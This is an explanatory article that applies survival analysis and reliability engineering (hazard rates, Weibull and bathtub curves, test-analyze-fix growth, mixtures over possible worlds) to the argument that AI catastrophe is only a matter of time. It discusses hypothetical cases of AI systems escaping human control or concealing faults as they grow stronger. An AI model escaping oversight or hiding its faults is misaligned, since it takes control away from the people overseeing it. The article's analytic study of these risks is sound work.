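# Survival Analysis and Reliability Models of AI Catastrophe Risk

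## Hazard rates and the argument that AI catastrophe is only a matter of time

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as the death of a patient, the relapse of a disease or the failure of a pump. Engineers use the same mathematics under the name of reliability theory. Economists and philosophers also apply it to AI catastrophe, which has never happened. According to a popular argument, if AI carries some risk every year, catastrophe is only a matter of time. Whether that is right depends on how the yearly risk changes over time, which survival analysis has exact terms to describe.

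Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or anything worse, such as human extinction. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how regulators might slow AI companies down, also treats irreversible loss of control as the event to avoid. If an AI system breaks out of a test environment and its developers then shut it down, that is not a catastrophe in this sense. Because a catastrophe can happen at most once, nobody can estimate its rate by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires.

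### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

The survival function, S(t), is the probability of no catastrophe by time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval dt the chance of catastrophe, given survival so far, is h(t) dt, and so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t) dt)

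Subtracting S(t) from both sides, dividing by dt and letting the interval shrink gives

S′(t) = −h(t) S(t), or h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t)

The expression −S′(t)/S(t) is minus the slope of ln S(t). Adding up those slopes from 0 to t, and using ln S(0) = 0, gives ln S(t) = −H(t), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard: the hazard added up from the start to time t. Therefore

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

and the probability of catastrophe by time t is 1 − exp(−H(t)).

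Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe in that year is slightly lower, about 11 percent, because a catastrophe in one month rules out another in a later month. Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

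A hazard rate is conditional on the catastrophe not having happened yet, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the hazard is 2 percent a year forever. At the start, the chance that the catastrophe falls in the 51st year is only 0.7 percent, because it will probably have happened earlier. For people who have reached the 51st year, the chance is still 2 percent. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an essay that tries applying mortality tables to the human species, notes that the hazard need not decline as the survivors become few.

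### The argument, premise by premise

The best-known version of this argument comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), the host asks him how likely it is that superintelligent AI (AI that outperforms humans in every domain) will destroy civilization. Yampolskiy asks over what timeframe, and the host says a hundred years. Yampolskiy then compares controlling such a system to building a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to work on the first try and "continue to have zero bugs for a hundred years or more". He grants that defenders can keep up for a while, but says they cannot do so indefinitely because they have an unlimited surface to defend and an attacker needs only one exploit.

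In September 2026 he made the same case on the podcast The Great Simplification, saying that once general superintelligence exists "it's a question of time before it decides to do something with us". He also explained that his figure of 99 percent or more is his way of saying that the thing cannot be done, and that the individual nines mean nothing because the figure did not come from a model.

Written out, the argument runs like this:

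1. Someone builds AI powerful enough that losing control of it could be irreversible.
2. Many actors run such systems.
3. They go on running them for many years, with no date at which the danger ends.
4. Each year there is some chance of an irreversible failure.
5. Therefore a catastrophe, sooner or later, is nearly certain.

Yampolskiy does not dispute any of this. His conclusion is conditional on someone building general superintelligence, and he wants to ban it permanently before anyone does.

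His version of the argument depends little on the number of actors. He says that it makes no difference whether the US, China or any particular company builds the system. The number of actors mattered a great deal in an older form of the argument. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 address, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told his fellow scientists that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would "blow up, through accident, or folly, or madness", and that this was a statistical truth.

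If a failure at any one company would be a catastrophe for everyone, the companies' hazards add up, so more companies mean a higher total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested as an example a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with three frontier companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows this scenario but stresses that such numbers are not estimates. Three companies exactly at the cap would have a combined hazard of 0.03 a month, or 0.36 a year, which gives a 30 percent chance of catastrophe within the year, against 11 percent for one company. Simple addition overstates the total if the companies would all fail from the same flaw at the same moment. Adding companies raises the hazard, but it gives no reason why the hazard should not fall later.

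The years do the rest. With a 2 percent chance each year, given survival so far, the probability of getting through n years is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of catastrophe is then 64 percent after 50 years and 87 percent after 100. Smaller constant chances end in the same place, only later:

| Chance each year | By year 50 | By year 100 | By year 500 | Years until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
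| 2% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% | 228 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 92% | 919 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 4,603 |

So the argument does not need a large hazard, which is much of its appeal, but it does need one that does not fall too fast. If h(t) never drops below some fixed floor c > 0, then H(t) is at least c × t, S(t) is at most exp(−ct), and survival shrinks towards zero. The argument relies on this floor, but the fourth premise does not supply it, because "some chance each year" means only that the hazard is never zero. A hazard of 2 percent in the first year that halves every year after that is never zero, yet it adds up to 0.04 over all time, a total risk of just under 4 percent. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* concludes more generally that indefinite survival is possible if the hazard falls fast enough.

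Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee an AI system that never makes a mistake. Even if he is right, this shows only that the hazard is above zero, not that it stays above one in a thousand or any other positive floor. His remark about the widening cognitive gap comes closer to supporting a floor, since a growing gap would give a rising hazard, but it is a forecast about AI and human defences and does not follow from the impossibility of guarantees.

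*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that opens with Yampolskiy's analogy, suggests that a machine that keeps learning, and so keeps modifying itself, would eventually reach an unsafe state if only a tiny fraction of the modifications that keep it running are safe. The hazard rate would have a floor if every modification were an independent draw with the same chance of being unsafe. But if the machine or its overseers got better at screening modifications, that chance could shrink, and eventual failure might not be certain.

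A second gap in the argument is the step from a slip to a catastrophe. Fridman objected that getting a model to do something unintended is a long way from harming billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that damage is proportional to what a system can do, so today's failures are small because today's systems are limited. The essay on survivorship curves has a suitable model for this, in which disasters arrive at rate λ and each has probability p of being terminal, so the hazard is p × λ and S(t) = exp(−pλt). A record of frequent slips is good evidence about λ but much weaker evidence about p, which is what Yampolskiy and his critics disagree about.

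Snow put a date on his prediction. He said it was certain that, without an agreement on nuclear tests, some bombs would go off within ten years at most. Even 95 percent confidence in that would take a hazard of about 0.3 a year. He could estimate from physics how quickly a state could build a bomb (perhaps six years), but he could not derive that hazard from it. No nuclear weapon went off outside a test in the following decade, though several states did sign a partial test ban in 1963, so his condition held only in part. A missed date can refute a hazard of a given size, but it does not rule out a lower floor under the hazard. An inevitability argument that gives no value for the floor cannot be refuted this way, and for the same reason it provides no estimate of when the event will happen.

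### Which clock

The discussion so far has measured time in calendar years, but other units are possible. The relevant quantity is exposure, the time or number of uses during which the catastrophe could have happened. Years before any AI system could escape human control do not count as exposure. After that point, one could count exposure in years, deployments, or units of capability gained.

The survival probability at a given date is the same whether time is measured in years or in deployments, but the shape of the hazard is not. The hazard per year equals the hazard per deployment multiplied by the number of deployments per year. Suppose every deployment is equally dangerous, the hazard in the first year is one in two thousand, and the number of deployments doubles annually. The hazard per deployment is then constant, but the hazard per year doubles annually, and the chance of catastrophe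 within ten years is about 40 percent. If the hazard per year stayed at its first-year level, the chance would be 0.5 percent.

The choice of clock goes back to a distinction in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent in it; the standard example is the chance of an asteroid strike. Step risk, which Bostrom also calls transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that it does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Applied to AI, state hazard accumulates with time spent at a capability level, and step hazard accumulates with each advance to a stronger model. On a graph of survival against time, state hazard is a downward slope, while a single risky step is a sudden drop, after which the curve continues from a lower level.

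The argument that catastrophe is only a matter of time assumes a recurring danger, so it does not apply to a risk taken only once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk spikes, then probably stops growing, either because the catastrophe has occurred or because the superintelligence can prevent any others. Similarly, Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Someone who keeps playing roulette eventually dies, but a patient has the operation once, and a 20 percent chance of dying in it does not grow with time afterward.

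Yampolskiy would reply that the operation never ends, because the system goes on learning, modifying itself and meeting hostile people. No formula can settle this disagreement. If a superintelligence stays under control once it has been brought under control, the third premise (many years of continuing danger) fails. If each new version has to be brought under control again, each is another step with its own hazard, and the hazards accumulate.

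Recent models include both kinds of hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) splits the hazard at each moment into a state part, which depends on the current capability level, and a step part, which depends on that level and on how fast capability is rising. During a pause, the step part falls to zero but the state part continues. In the paper's baseline scenario, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and the two parts contribute equally, so each adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the cumulative hazard. If the same rise in capability took twice as long and safety knowledge at each level were unchanged, the step part would stay at 0.69 and the state part would double to 1.39, raising the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent.

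Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue more generally that faster progress means less time at each level of technology, which is one of their reasons to think acceleration can lower the total risk. Their 2025 version adds that if any risky technology already exists, halting progress is not safe either.

The calculation leaves out the safety research done in the extra months, which is the main reason for slowing down. In the scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of that research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36, which could easily outweigh the state hazard from the added months. But the 0.36 comes from the calibration, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

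### Worlds with different hazards

The best way to handle an unknown like this one is to consider several possible worlds, each with its own hazard, only one of which is real. In Gan's scenario, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months, so about 17 months of research cuts it by a factor of 64. In a world where the research is half as productive, the same effort cuts the hazard by a factor of 8. A regulator has to write the rules before learning which of these two worlds is the real one.

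The within-world hazard is the hazard in one given world. The aggregate hazard is the average over all the worlds a person thinks possible, with each world weighted by the person's credence in it and by its chance of having survived so far. Someone who gives equal credence to a world with a hazard of 4 percent a year and a world with none starts with an aggregate hazard of 2 percent. This equals the constant hazard in the example above at first, but it falls over time because each year of survival shifts weight toward the world with no hazard.

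The aggregate hazard can fall for two reasons. Conditions inside a world may improve as developers fix faults or defences catch up. Engineers describe such declines with Weibull curves, in which the hazard changes as a power of time. The mix of worlds may also change, because dangerous worlds are less likely to have lasted this long and so count for less in the average. A reader's comment under *Survivorship curves and existential risk* gives a medical equivalent. If only some people are susceptible to a certain cancer, the rate of new deaths from it eventually drops as the susceptible die off, though nobody's own risk has gone down. The commenter was not sure that the idea applies to the survival of whole populations.

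In the example with two worlds, each year without catastrophe shifts credence towards the harmless world and lowers the calculated average hazard from its initial 2 percent. But if people in fact live in the other world, their hazard is still 4 percent a year.

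## When the hazard in one world really changes: Weibull and bathtub curves

Within a single world, repairs and better defences can lower the hazard, and more numerous or more powerful systems can raise it. The Weibull distribution describes a falling, constant or rising hazard with one formula.

### The Weibull hazard

The cumulative hazard of a Weibull curve is

H(t) = (t/λ)^k

and the hazard rate is its slope:

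h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

Here λ is a length of time, unrelated to the disaster rate λ in the previous section. When t reaches λ, the cumulative hazard is 1 and survival is 37 percent, whatever the value of k.

The number k sets the shape of the hazard curve. If k = 1, the hazard is constant at 1/λ. If k is above 1, the hazard rises; with k = 2 it doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, but more and more slowly. With k = 0.5 it halves whenever the elapsed time quadruples, so a hazard that halves between year 10 and year 40 does not halve again until year 160.

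NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, gives the example of car fuel pumps with k = 1.5 and λ = 8,000 hours of use. At 800 hours a year, about 30 percent of the pumps fail within five years. By the formula, a new pump has a 3 percent chance of failing in its first year, and a pump that has lasted four years has an almost 10 percent chance of failing in its fifth.

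The handbook also gives a theoretical reason for using the Weibull curve. If a system fails as soon as the first of many identical parts fails, its time to failure approaches a Weibull distribution as the number of parts grows. An AI catastrophe would fit this description if it could come by any of many similar routes, but the routes may be few and unlike each other. The theorem also does not give a value for k.

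Engineers have often assumed a Weibull curve without checking that it fits. In *An Investigation of the Burn-in and Related Problems*, Lawrence (1964) complained that most people who used Weibull curves for semiconductors had little statistical support for them. He worked out bounds on survival that need only a falling hazard, the average lifetime and one point on the survival curve. Researchers have since fitted Weibull curves to AI agents' failures on long tasks, but those failures, unlike AI catastrophes, happen often enough to count.

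### Why a falling hazard may not be enough

The probability of never having a catastrophe is exp(−H(∞)), where H(∞) is the hazard added up over all time. This probability is positive if H(∞) is finite and zero if H(∞) is infinite.

A hazard with a fixed positive floor has an infinite sum over time, and the inevitability argument relies on this case. A Weibull hazard with k below 1 has no such floor, because it eventually drops below any positive number. But its sum up to time t, (t/λ)^k, still grows without limit for any k above zero, so survival tends to zero, only more slowly.

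The table compares three hazards that each give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the first 10 years.

| Hazard | Hazard in year 100 | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 1,000 | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% a year | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 0.17% a year | 72% | 35% | 0 |
| Halves every 10 years | 0.001% a year | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A 10 percent risk in the first decade corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105. Under the constant hazard, every decade adds another 0.105, so the probability of surviving to year 100 is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard grows with the square root of time and takes 1,000 years to reach the level that the constant hazard reaches in 100. With the halving hazard, the second decade adds half as much as the first, and the third adds a quarter as much. The total never exceeds twice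 the first decade's amount, so the survival probability never drops below 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

Over one century the two falling hazards give similar survival probabilities, 72 and 81 percent, and they differ mostly in later centuries. Under the k = 0.5 curve, catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 430 years and reaches 99 percent probability after about 19,000. Someone could accept that this curve makes catastrophe certain in the long run and still find it much less alarming than the constant hazard. A rising hazard is far worse than either falling one. With k = 2 and the same first-decade risk, the probability of surviving to year 100 is 0.003 percent.

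A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t adds the same amount each time the elapsed time doubles, as much between years 1,000 and 2,000 as between years 10 and 20, so its sum over all time is infinite. A hazard that falls as any higher power, such as 1/t^1.1, has a finite sum. A Weibull hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), and because k is always positive, it never falls as fast as 1/t and its sum is always infinite. Anyone who models AI risk with a Weibull curve therefore assumes that catastrophe is eventually certain, whatever k they choose.

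By contrast, a hazard that falls by a constant proportion in each period always has a finite sum over time. Gan's scenario, in which safety research halves the hazard every few months, would be an example if the halving continued forever and nothing else raised the hazard.

### The bathtub curve

A hazard can fall for a while and then rise. The best-known curve of this kind is the bathtub curve, named for its shape. According to NIST, it begins with an early failure period, when the failure rate is high but drops quickly, typically over weeks or a few months. The rate then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and finally climbs as materials wear out. *Bathtub and Related Failure Rate Characterizations* (Glaser 1978) describes human mortality the same way, with hereditary defects killing some people early, accidents killing at a steady rate through the middle years, and accumulated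 damage killing the old.

One way to build the curve is to let each part have its own cause and add the hazards together. This works when the causes are independent and any of them is enough for failure. The chance of surviving all of them is then the product of the separate survival probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the cumulative hazards add, and so do their slopes:

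h(t) = early failures + steady hazard + wear-out

The early part can be a Weibull hazard with k below 1, the steady part a constant, and the wear-out part a Weibull hazard with k above 1. Take the made-up example h(t) = 0.01/√t + 0.002 + 0.00001t², with t in years:

| Year | Early failures | Steady | Wear-out | Total hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.20% | 0.001% | 1.20% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
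| 30 | 0.18% | 0.20% | 0.90% | 1.28% |
| 50 | 0.14% | 0.20% | 2.50% | 2.84% |

The total hazard halves in the first nine years, then turns upward. The chance of failure within 50 years is 48 percent, and wear-out accounts for most of it. An observer in year 9 would have seen the hazard fall but could not have predicted the rise from that trend, because the two have separate causes.

Manufacturers reduce early failures by burn-in, which means running components before sale so that the weak ones fail in the factory. Lawrence reports that they did this almost universally with semiconductors, which went into missiles and satellites where nobody could replace a failed part. He cites ARINC Research Corporation tests of 10,300 devices, which found no wear-out and a falling failure rate in almost every case. Burn-in helps with any item whose hazard falls with age, but if the hazard rises, it only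 uses up some of the item's life.

Burn-in makes a batch of chips more reliable by removing the ones that were going to fail soon. It does not improve the chips that pass. Because the gain comes from selection, it depends on having many chips and being able to throw some away.

### What reliability engineers found

In 1978, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, two engineers at United Airlines, published an analysis of aircraft equipment. According to Reliable's trade guide *The Six Failure Patterns*, they sorted the failure records into six patterns and found that only 4 percent of the items followed the bathtub curve, while about 89 percent had no wear-out zone. Their analysis is the best-known evidence against NIST's statement that the bathtub shape describes most products.

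Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* gives all six shares, though it mislabels them as shares of failures when they are shares of items:

| Pattern | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Bathtub | 4% |
| Level or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% |
| Gradual rise, no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, quick rise to a level rate | 7% |
| Constant | 14% |
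| Early failures, then level or very slowly rising | 68% |

The first and last rows add up to 72 percent of the items, which had a high early failure rate that then dropped. Only 6 percent of the items ended in a pronounced wear-out. These shares describe one airline's equipment. Reliable also reports NASA's summary of this work and two later studies, from Sweden in 1973 and the US Navy in 1982, in which failures unrelated to age made up between 77 and 92 percent of the total.

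Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, argue that hazard functions in practice are unlikely to be falling near time zero, and they urge great care in using the hazard function to justify burn-in. The Weibull hazard with k below 1 is an extreme case of a falling hazard, since it is infinite at time zero. Lawrence mentions an engineer named Peck, whose semiconductor devices had a failure rate that first rose and then fell, and who had a physical explanation for the rise. But Lawrence thought most of the tests supported a rate that falls throughout.

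This criticism is compatible with the airline's figures if the failure rate drops early for the group but not for its individual members. Suppose a few units in a batch have bad solder joints. Even these units take a little time to fail, so the batch's failure rate may start low and rise briefly. It then drops as the bad units disappear, although no unit has become more reliable. Glaser proved that some mixtures of two populations have a complete bathtub curve, and he suggests a realistic case in which items that wear out are mixed with items prone to sudden early failure. An engineer who sees a bathtub curve for a whole batch cannot tell from the curve whether each unit goes through three phases or different units fail for different reasons.

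AI risk concerns a single world, so nobody can burn in a batch of worlds and keep the good ones. The hazard really declines only if some process makes this world safer, and the early part of the bathtub curve does not guarantee such a process.

### Reliability growth

Engineers can make a single system safer by running it until it fails, finding out why, changing the design and running it again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study for the US Department of Defense, calls this process "test, analyze and fix" and reviews the models planners use to predict how quickly it improves reliability.

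The oldest dates from 1964, when an engineer named Duane tracked the development testing of aircraft accessories. He noticed that when he plotted total failures against total test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Crow turned this into a probability model in 1974. If T is the accumulated test time, the expected number of failures so far is μT^β, and the current failure rate is

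r(T) = μβT^(β−1)

The constant μ sets the scale. If β is below 1, failures become rarer as testing goes on, and if it is above 1 they become more frequent.

With μ = 1 and β = 0.5, the engineers have seen about 10 failures after 100 hours, and the system fails about once every 20 hours. After 10,000 hours they have seen about 100 failures, and the system fails once every 200 hours. Testing for a hundred times as long has made the system ten times as reliable and produced about 90 more failures.

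This is the Weibull formula with different symbols, and people sometimes call the Duane and Crow model a Weibull process. But the model counts the failures of a system that engineers keep repairing, while the Weibull distribution gives the age at which an unrepaired unit first fails. The National Research Council points out that once testing and fixing end, the model keeps the system's failure rate constant at its last value. In the example, a system released after 10,000 hours would go on failing once in 200 hours, on average, for as long as people used it. The hazard then has a positive lower bound, which the inevitability argument needs.

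The gains are largest at the beginning because the most frequent faults show up first. Suppose a system has three faults, which cause a failure every 10, 100 and 10,000 hours on average. After 1,000 hours of testing, the engineers have almost certainly found and repaired the first two, and the failure rate has dropped by 99.9 percent. But the chance that they have met the rarest fault is under 10 percent. If that fault could end human control, the drop in ordinary failures is very weak evidence about the risk of losing control.

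Engineers can repair a fault only after it has caused a failure, or at least a visible near miss. If a fault's first failure is the catastrophe itself, repairing other faults does not reduce the hazard from that fault. Reliability growth can lower the hazard of an AI catastrophe only if dangerous faults cause smaller failures first, and if people survive, notice and understand those failures.

Yampolskiy claims that today's failures are small because today's systems are limited. This implies that at least some of the dangerous faults are already visible in a harmless form, which favours reliability growth. That advantage would disappear if stronger systems introduced new faults or concealed the old ones, and his comparison with a perpetual motion machine assumes something like this.

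Repairs can also leave the old fault in place or add a new one, so National Research Council guidance has engineers retest after every change. Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 software reliability model treats the failure rate after each repair as a random quantity that tends to be lower than before but can be higher.

Reliability growth holds only for the conditions in which the system was tested. The National Research Council gives the example of a system tested first in the cold and then in the heat. Even if engineers fix every fault that appears in the cold, the system may fail more often in the second test than in the first. Planners allow for a milder version of this problem. In one typical plan, they aim for 90 hours between failures at the end of development so that they will have 81 hours in operational tests, where new kinds of failure may appear.

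### What could play each part in AI

Fixes after release are the closest match to reliability growth. Users find ways to make a model misbehave, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and each repaired weakness stops contributing to the hazard. Giving the model new tools or letting it act with less supervision is like the engineers' move from cold tests to hot ones, and some of the earlier gains in reliability may not carry over.

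Testing before release resembles burn-in, and here selection does lower the hazard in this world. A developer can discard a model that fails its tests, so the models that reach the public are less dangerous on average. Like chip makers, developers speed up testing by applying unusual stress, for instance by hiring people to attack the model. But the results are hard to convert to ordinary use. For semiconductors tested at 125°C instead of 25°C, NIST calculates that each hour of testing counts as 133 hours of normal use for one value of the relevant physical constant, and as 17,597 hours if that constant is twice as large. NIST adds that different causes of failure generally need different conversion factors. Nobody has a theory that gives such a factor for a model under attack by testers.

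Every stronger model starts the early period of high hazard again, which would give the hazard a sawtooth shape. Suppose each model's hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every three months as developers fix it, and a new model replaces it after a year. The hazard falls by a factor of 16 during each model's life, but each model still adds 0.0034 to the cumulative hazard. Over a century this gives a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, and the probability of survival tends to zero as it would under a constant hazard of 0.34 percent a year. If a new model came out every three months, each would be replaced when its hazard had only halved, and the average hazard would be 0.72 percent a year.

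Whether people can survive this indefinitely depends on how much hazard each model adds compared with the one before, not on how quickly each model improves. If every model added 10 percent less than its predecessor, all future models together would add 0.034 to the cumulative hazard, a total risk of about 3 percent. If every model added 10 percent more, the total risk would pass 50 percent in the 33rd year. Airline maintenance gives some reason to expect early failures to return with each new model. For many of the complex items that Nowlan and Heap studied, scheduled overhauls raised the failure rate, because taking apart and reassembling a stable machine made it prone to early failures again.

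Wear-out is the part of the bathtub curve that fits AI least well. A model's stored parameters do not corrode, and the National Research Council notes that ordinary software responds identically each time it runs the same operation. A late rise in the hazard would have to come from people running more systems, using more capable ones, or entrusting more to them.

The risk of catastrophe can rise even as AI systems become more reliable, if use grows fast enough. Suppose developers fix faults along a Duane curve with β = 0.5, and cumulative use of AI doubles every year. The failure rate per use then falls by 29 percent a year. But cumulative failures grow with the square root of cumulative use, so both they and the number of new failures each year rise by 41 percent a year. If a fixed share of failures were terminal, the yearly hazard of catastrophe would also rise by 41 percent a year, even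 though every system was becoming more reliable. Developers who measure safety per use and a public that cares about safety per year could then disagree about whether AI was getting safer, even if both had correct figures.

The hazard may instead follow an upside-down bathtub curve. Glaser also describes failure rates that rise, level off and later fall, which he says occur in tests under abnormally high stress. The hazard of losing control was zero before anyone had built an AI system capable of escaping human control, so in calendar time the curve has to start by rising. People disagree about whether it will later fall.

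### Survival curves for a whole species

Anders Sandberg applied the same tools to humanity in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. He did not think anyone knew enough to produce a sensible mortality table for the species, and he offered the curves as qualitative guidance.

Sandberg starts from a constant background risk, from sources such as asteroids and supernovas, which gives exponential survival. The fossil record roughly fits this. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that groups of related species die out at a constant rate, whatever their age. Later work on foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures, found that a Weibull curve with k of about 1.2 fit slightly better than an exponential. On that curve, the chance of extinction rises from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one of 40 million. Other data on marine plankton show hints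 of a slight decline with age instead. Sandberg concludes that natural species survival is roughly exponential, so there is little sign that a species becomes safer as it gets older.

He expects humanity to differ because new dangerous technologies add to the ongoing risk, which bends the survival curve downward. He thinks exponential population growth counteracted this until recently, because a larger population can survive larger disasters.

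He also uses population growth as an example of a hazard that declines fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. If the population grows exponentially, the risk that a disaster kills everyone falls exponentially. Some populations die out early, while others become too large for any disaster to wipe out and last essentially forever. The same happens if humanity spreads into more independent groups that a local disaster cannot reach together. He warns that the analysis may fail if disasters grow along with the population or strike separate places at once. AI could cause both kinds of disaster, since a larger economy would probably run more AI systems, and copies of one model in different countries have the same faults.

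Sandberg's graphs plot survival on a logarithmic scale, where the steepness of the line is the hazard. If a one-off step, such as the arrival of a risky new technology, makes the line flatter afterwards, he thinks people should want it sooner, provided that taking it sooner does not make it more dangerous. Bostrom and the advocates of a pause disagree about whether that condition holds for superintelligence.

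The graphs also show why early reductions in the hazard increase survival more than late ones. At a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 13 percent. Halving the hazard at the start raises that to 37 percent, while halving it in year 50 raises it only to 22 percent. A reduction in year 50 would have to remove the hazard entirely to match the early halving.

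## How averaging over worlds makes the hazard fall

A group's failure rate can fall even when no member becomes safer, as in the batch of chips, where those with bad solder joints fail first. The classic demonstration uses air conditioning failures on passenger jets.

### Air conditioning on a fleet of jets

In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000), Proschan studied the air-conditioning systems of 13 Boeing 720s, using records of 213 intervals of flying time between failures. When he pooled the intervals, a system seemed less likely to fail in the next hour the longer it had run since its last repair. When he analyzed each aircraft separately, its failure rate was constant, but the rate differed from aircraft to aircraft.

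The pooled failure rate falls because of selection. Few of the systems that have run for 200 hours since a repair belong to aircraft whose systems fail every 50 hours on average, because most of those have already failed again. A simple fit with two groups puts 45 percent of the intervals in a group that lasts 48 hours on average and 55 percent in a group that lasts 130 hours. With those figures, the pooled failure rate is one per 73 hours just after a repair and one per 119 hours after 200 hours without a failure.

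Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, counts Proschan's paper among the first in reliability theory to deal with differences between repairable systems and credits it with making the field aware that repeated failures need proper analysis.

The evidence that each aircraft had a constant failure rate is thin, because each aircraft had few failures. Plane 7912 had 30 intervals of 1 to 261 hours, and *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) finds that a constant rate fits them, with a p-value of 0.56. But Whitaker and Samaniego (1989), in *Estimating the Reliability of Systems Subject to Imperfect Repair*, noticed that plane 7914 alternated between spells of long and short intervals. Proschan's test looked for a steady trend, so it could not detect these cycles. A test that can detect them gives a p-value of 0.0028,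 and Whitaker and Samaniego suggest that mechanics made superficial repairs with an occasional overhaul. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who also analyse aircraft air-conditioning failures in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, say that the times between a machine's failures typically change from one repair to the next because of ageing and imperfect maintenance.

The aircraft are therefore an imperfect example of constant rates, but Proschan's explanation does not depend on the aircraft. Any mixture of different constant rates has a falling rate, whether the mixture is over aircraft or possible worlds.

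### Two worlds

Suppose someone gives half their credence to a world with a constant hazard of 10 percent a year and half to a world with a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year. It helps to imagine 1,000 worlds, 500 of each type, and count how many have had no catastrophe:

| Year | Dangerous worlds left | Safer worlds left | Aggregate hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.05% |
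| 10 | 184 | 495 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 68 | 490 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 25 | 485 | 0.58% |
| 50 | 3 | 476 | 0.17% |

In year 10, catastrophe strikes about 18.4 of the 184 surviving dangerous worlds and 0.5 of the 495 surviving safer ones. That is 18.9 losses among 679 worlds, an aggregate hazard of 2.8 percent. By year 50 the aggregate hazard has fallen to a thirtieth of its starting value, although the hazard within each world has not changed.

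A person living in one of the 1,000 worlds can treat the counts as credences. In year 10, their credence that their world is dangerous is 184 out of 679, or 27 percent. Interpreted this way, the calculation is a Bayesian update on having survived so far.

The average hazard has to use credences updated each year on survival, which gives a 48 percent chance of reaching year 50. Keeping the starting credences would hold the average at 5.05 percent every year and put that chance at 8 percent. *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) makes the same point for mixtures in general, that a mixture's failure rate is the average over the survivors rather than an ordinary average of the failure rates.

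### The slope of the aggregate hazard

A short derivation shows how fast selection lowers the aggregate hazard. Let p_w be the starting credence in world w, h_w(t) its hazard and S_w(t) its survival probability. Its weight at time t is its share of the surviving total:

π_w(t) = p_w S_w(t) / Σ p_v S_v(t)

The sum runs over all the worlds. The aggregate hazard, written h̄(t), is the average of the hazards with these weights:

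h̄(t) = Σ π_w(t) h_w(t)

The top of the fraction for π_w shrinks at the proportional rate h_w, and the bottom shrinks at the proportional rate h̄. The weight therefore changes at the rate

π_w′ = π_w (h̄ − h_w)

A world with an above-average hazard loses weight, and a world with a below-average hazard gains it. Differentiating h̄ gives one term for changes in the hazards and one for changes in the weights:

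h̄′ = Σ π_w h_w′ + Σ π_w (h̄ − h_w) h_w

The last sum equals h̄² minus the average of h_w², which is minus the variance of the hazards. So

**slope of the aggregate hazard = average within-world slope − variance of the hazards among surviving worlds**

In the example with two worlds, the hazards are constant, so the first term is zero. At the start both hazards are 0.0495 away from the average, so the variance is 0.00245. The aggregate hazard should therefore fall by about 0.245 percentage points in the first year, and direct calculation shows it falling from 5.05 to 4.81 percent. By year 30 the dangerous world has so little weight that the variance is 0.00046, and the aggregate hazard falls by only 0.05 points a year.

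A variance is never negative, so selection can lower the aggregate hazard but never raise it. The aggregate hazard can therefore rise only if the hazards in the surviving worlds are rising on average, and faster than the aggregate. The decline also requires exposure to the risk. Before AI systems could cause a catastrophe, the hazard was zero in every world, so its variance was zero and selection removed no dangerous worlds.

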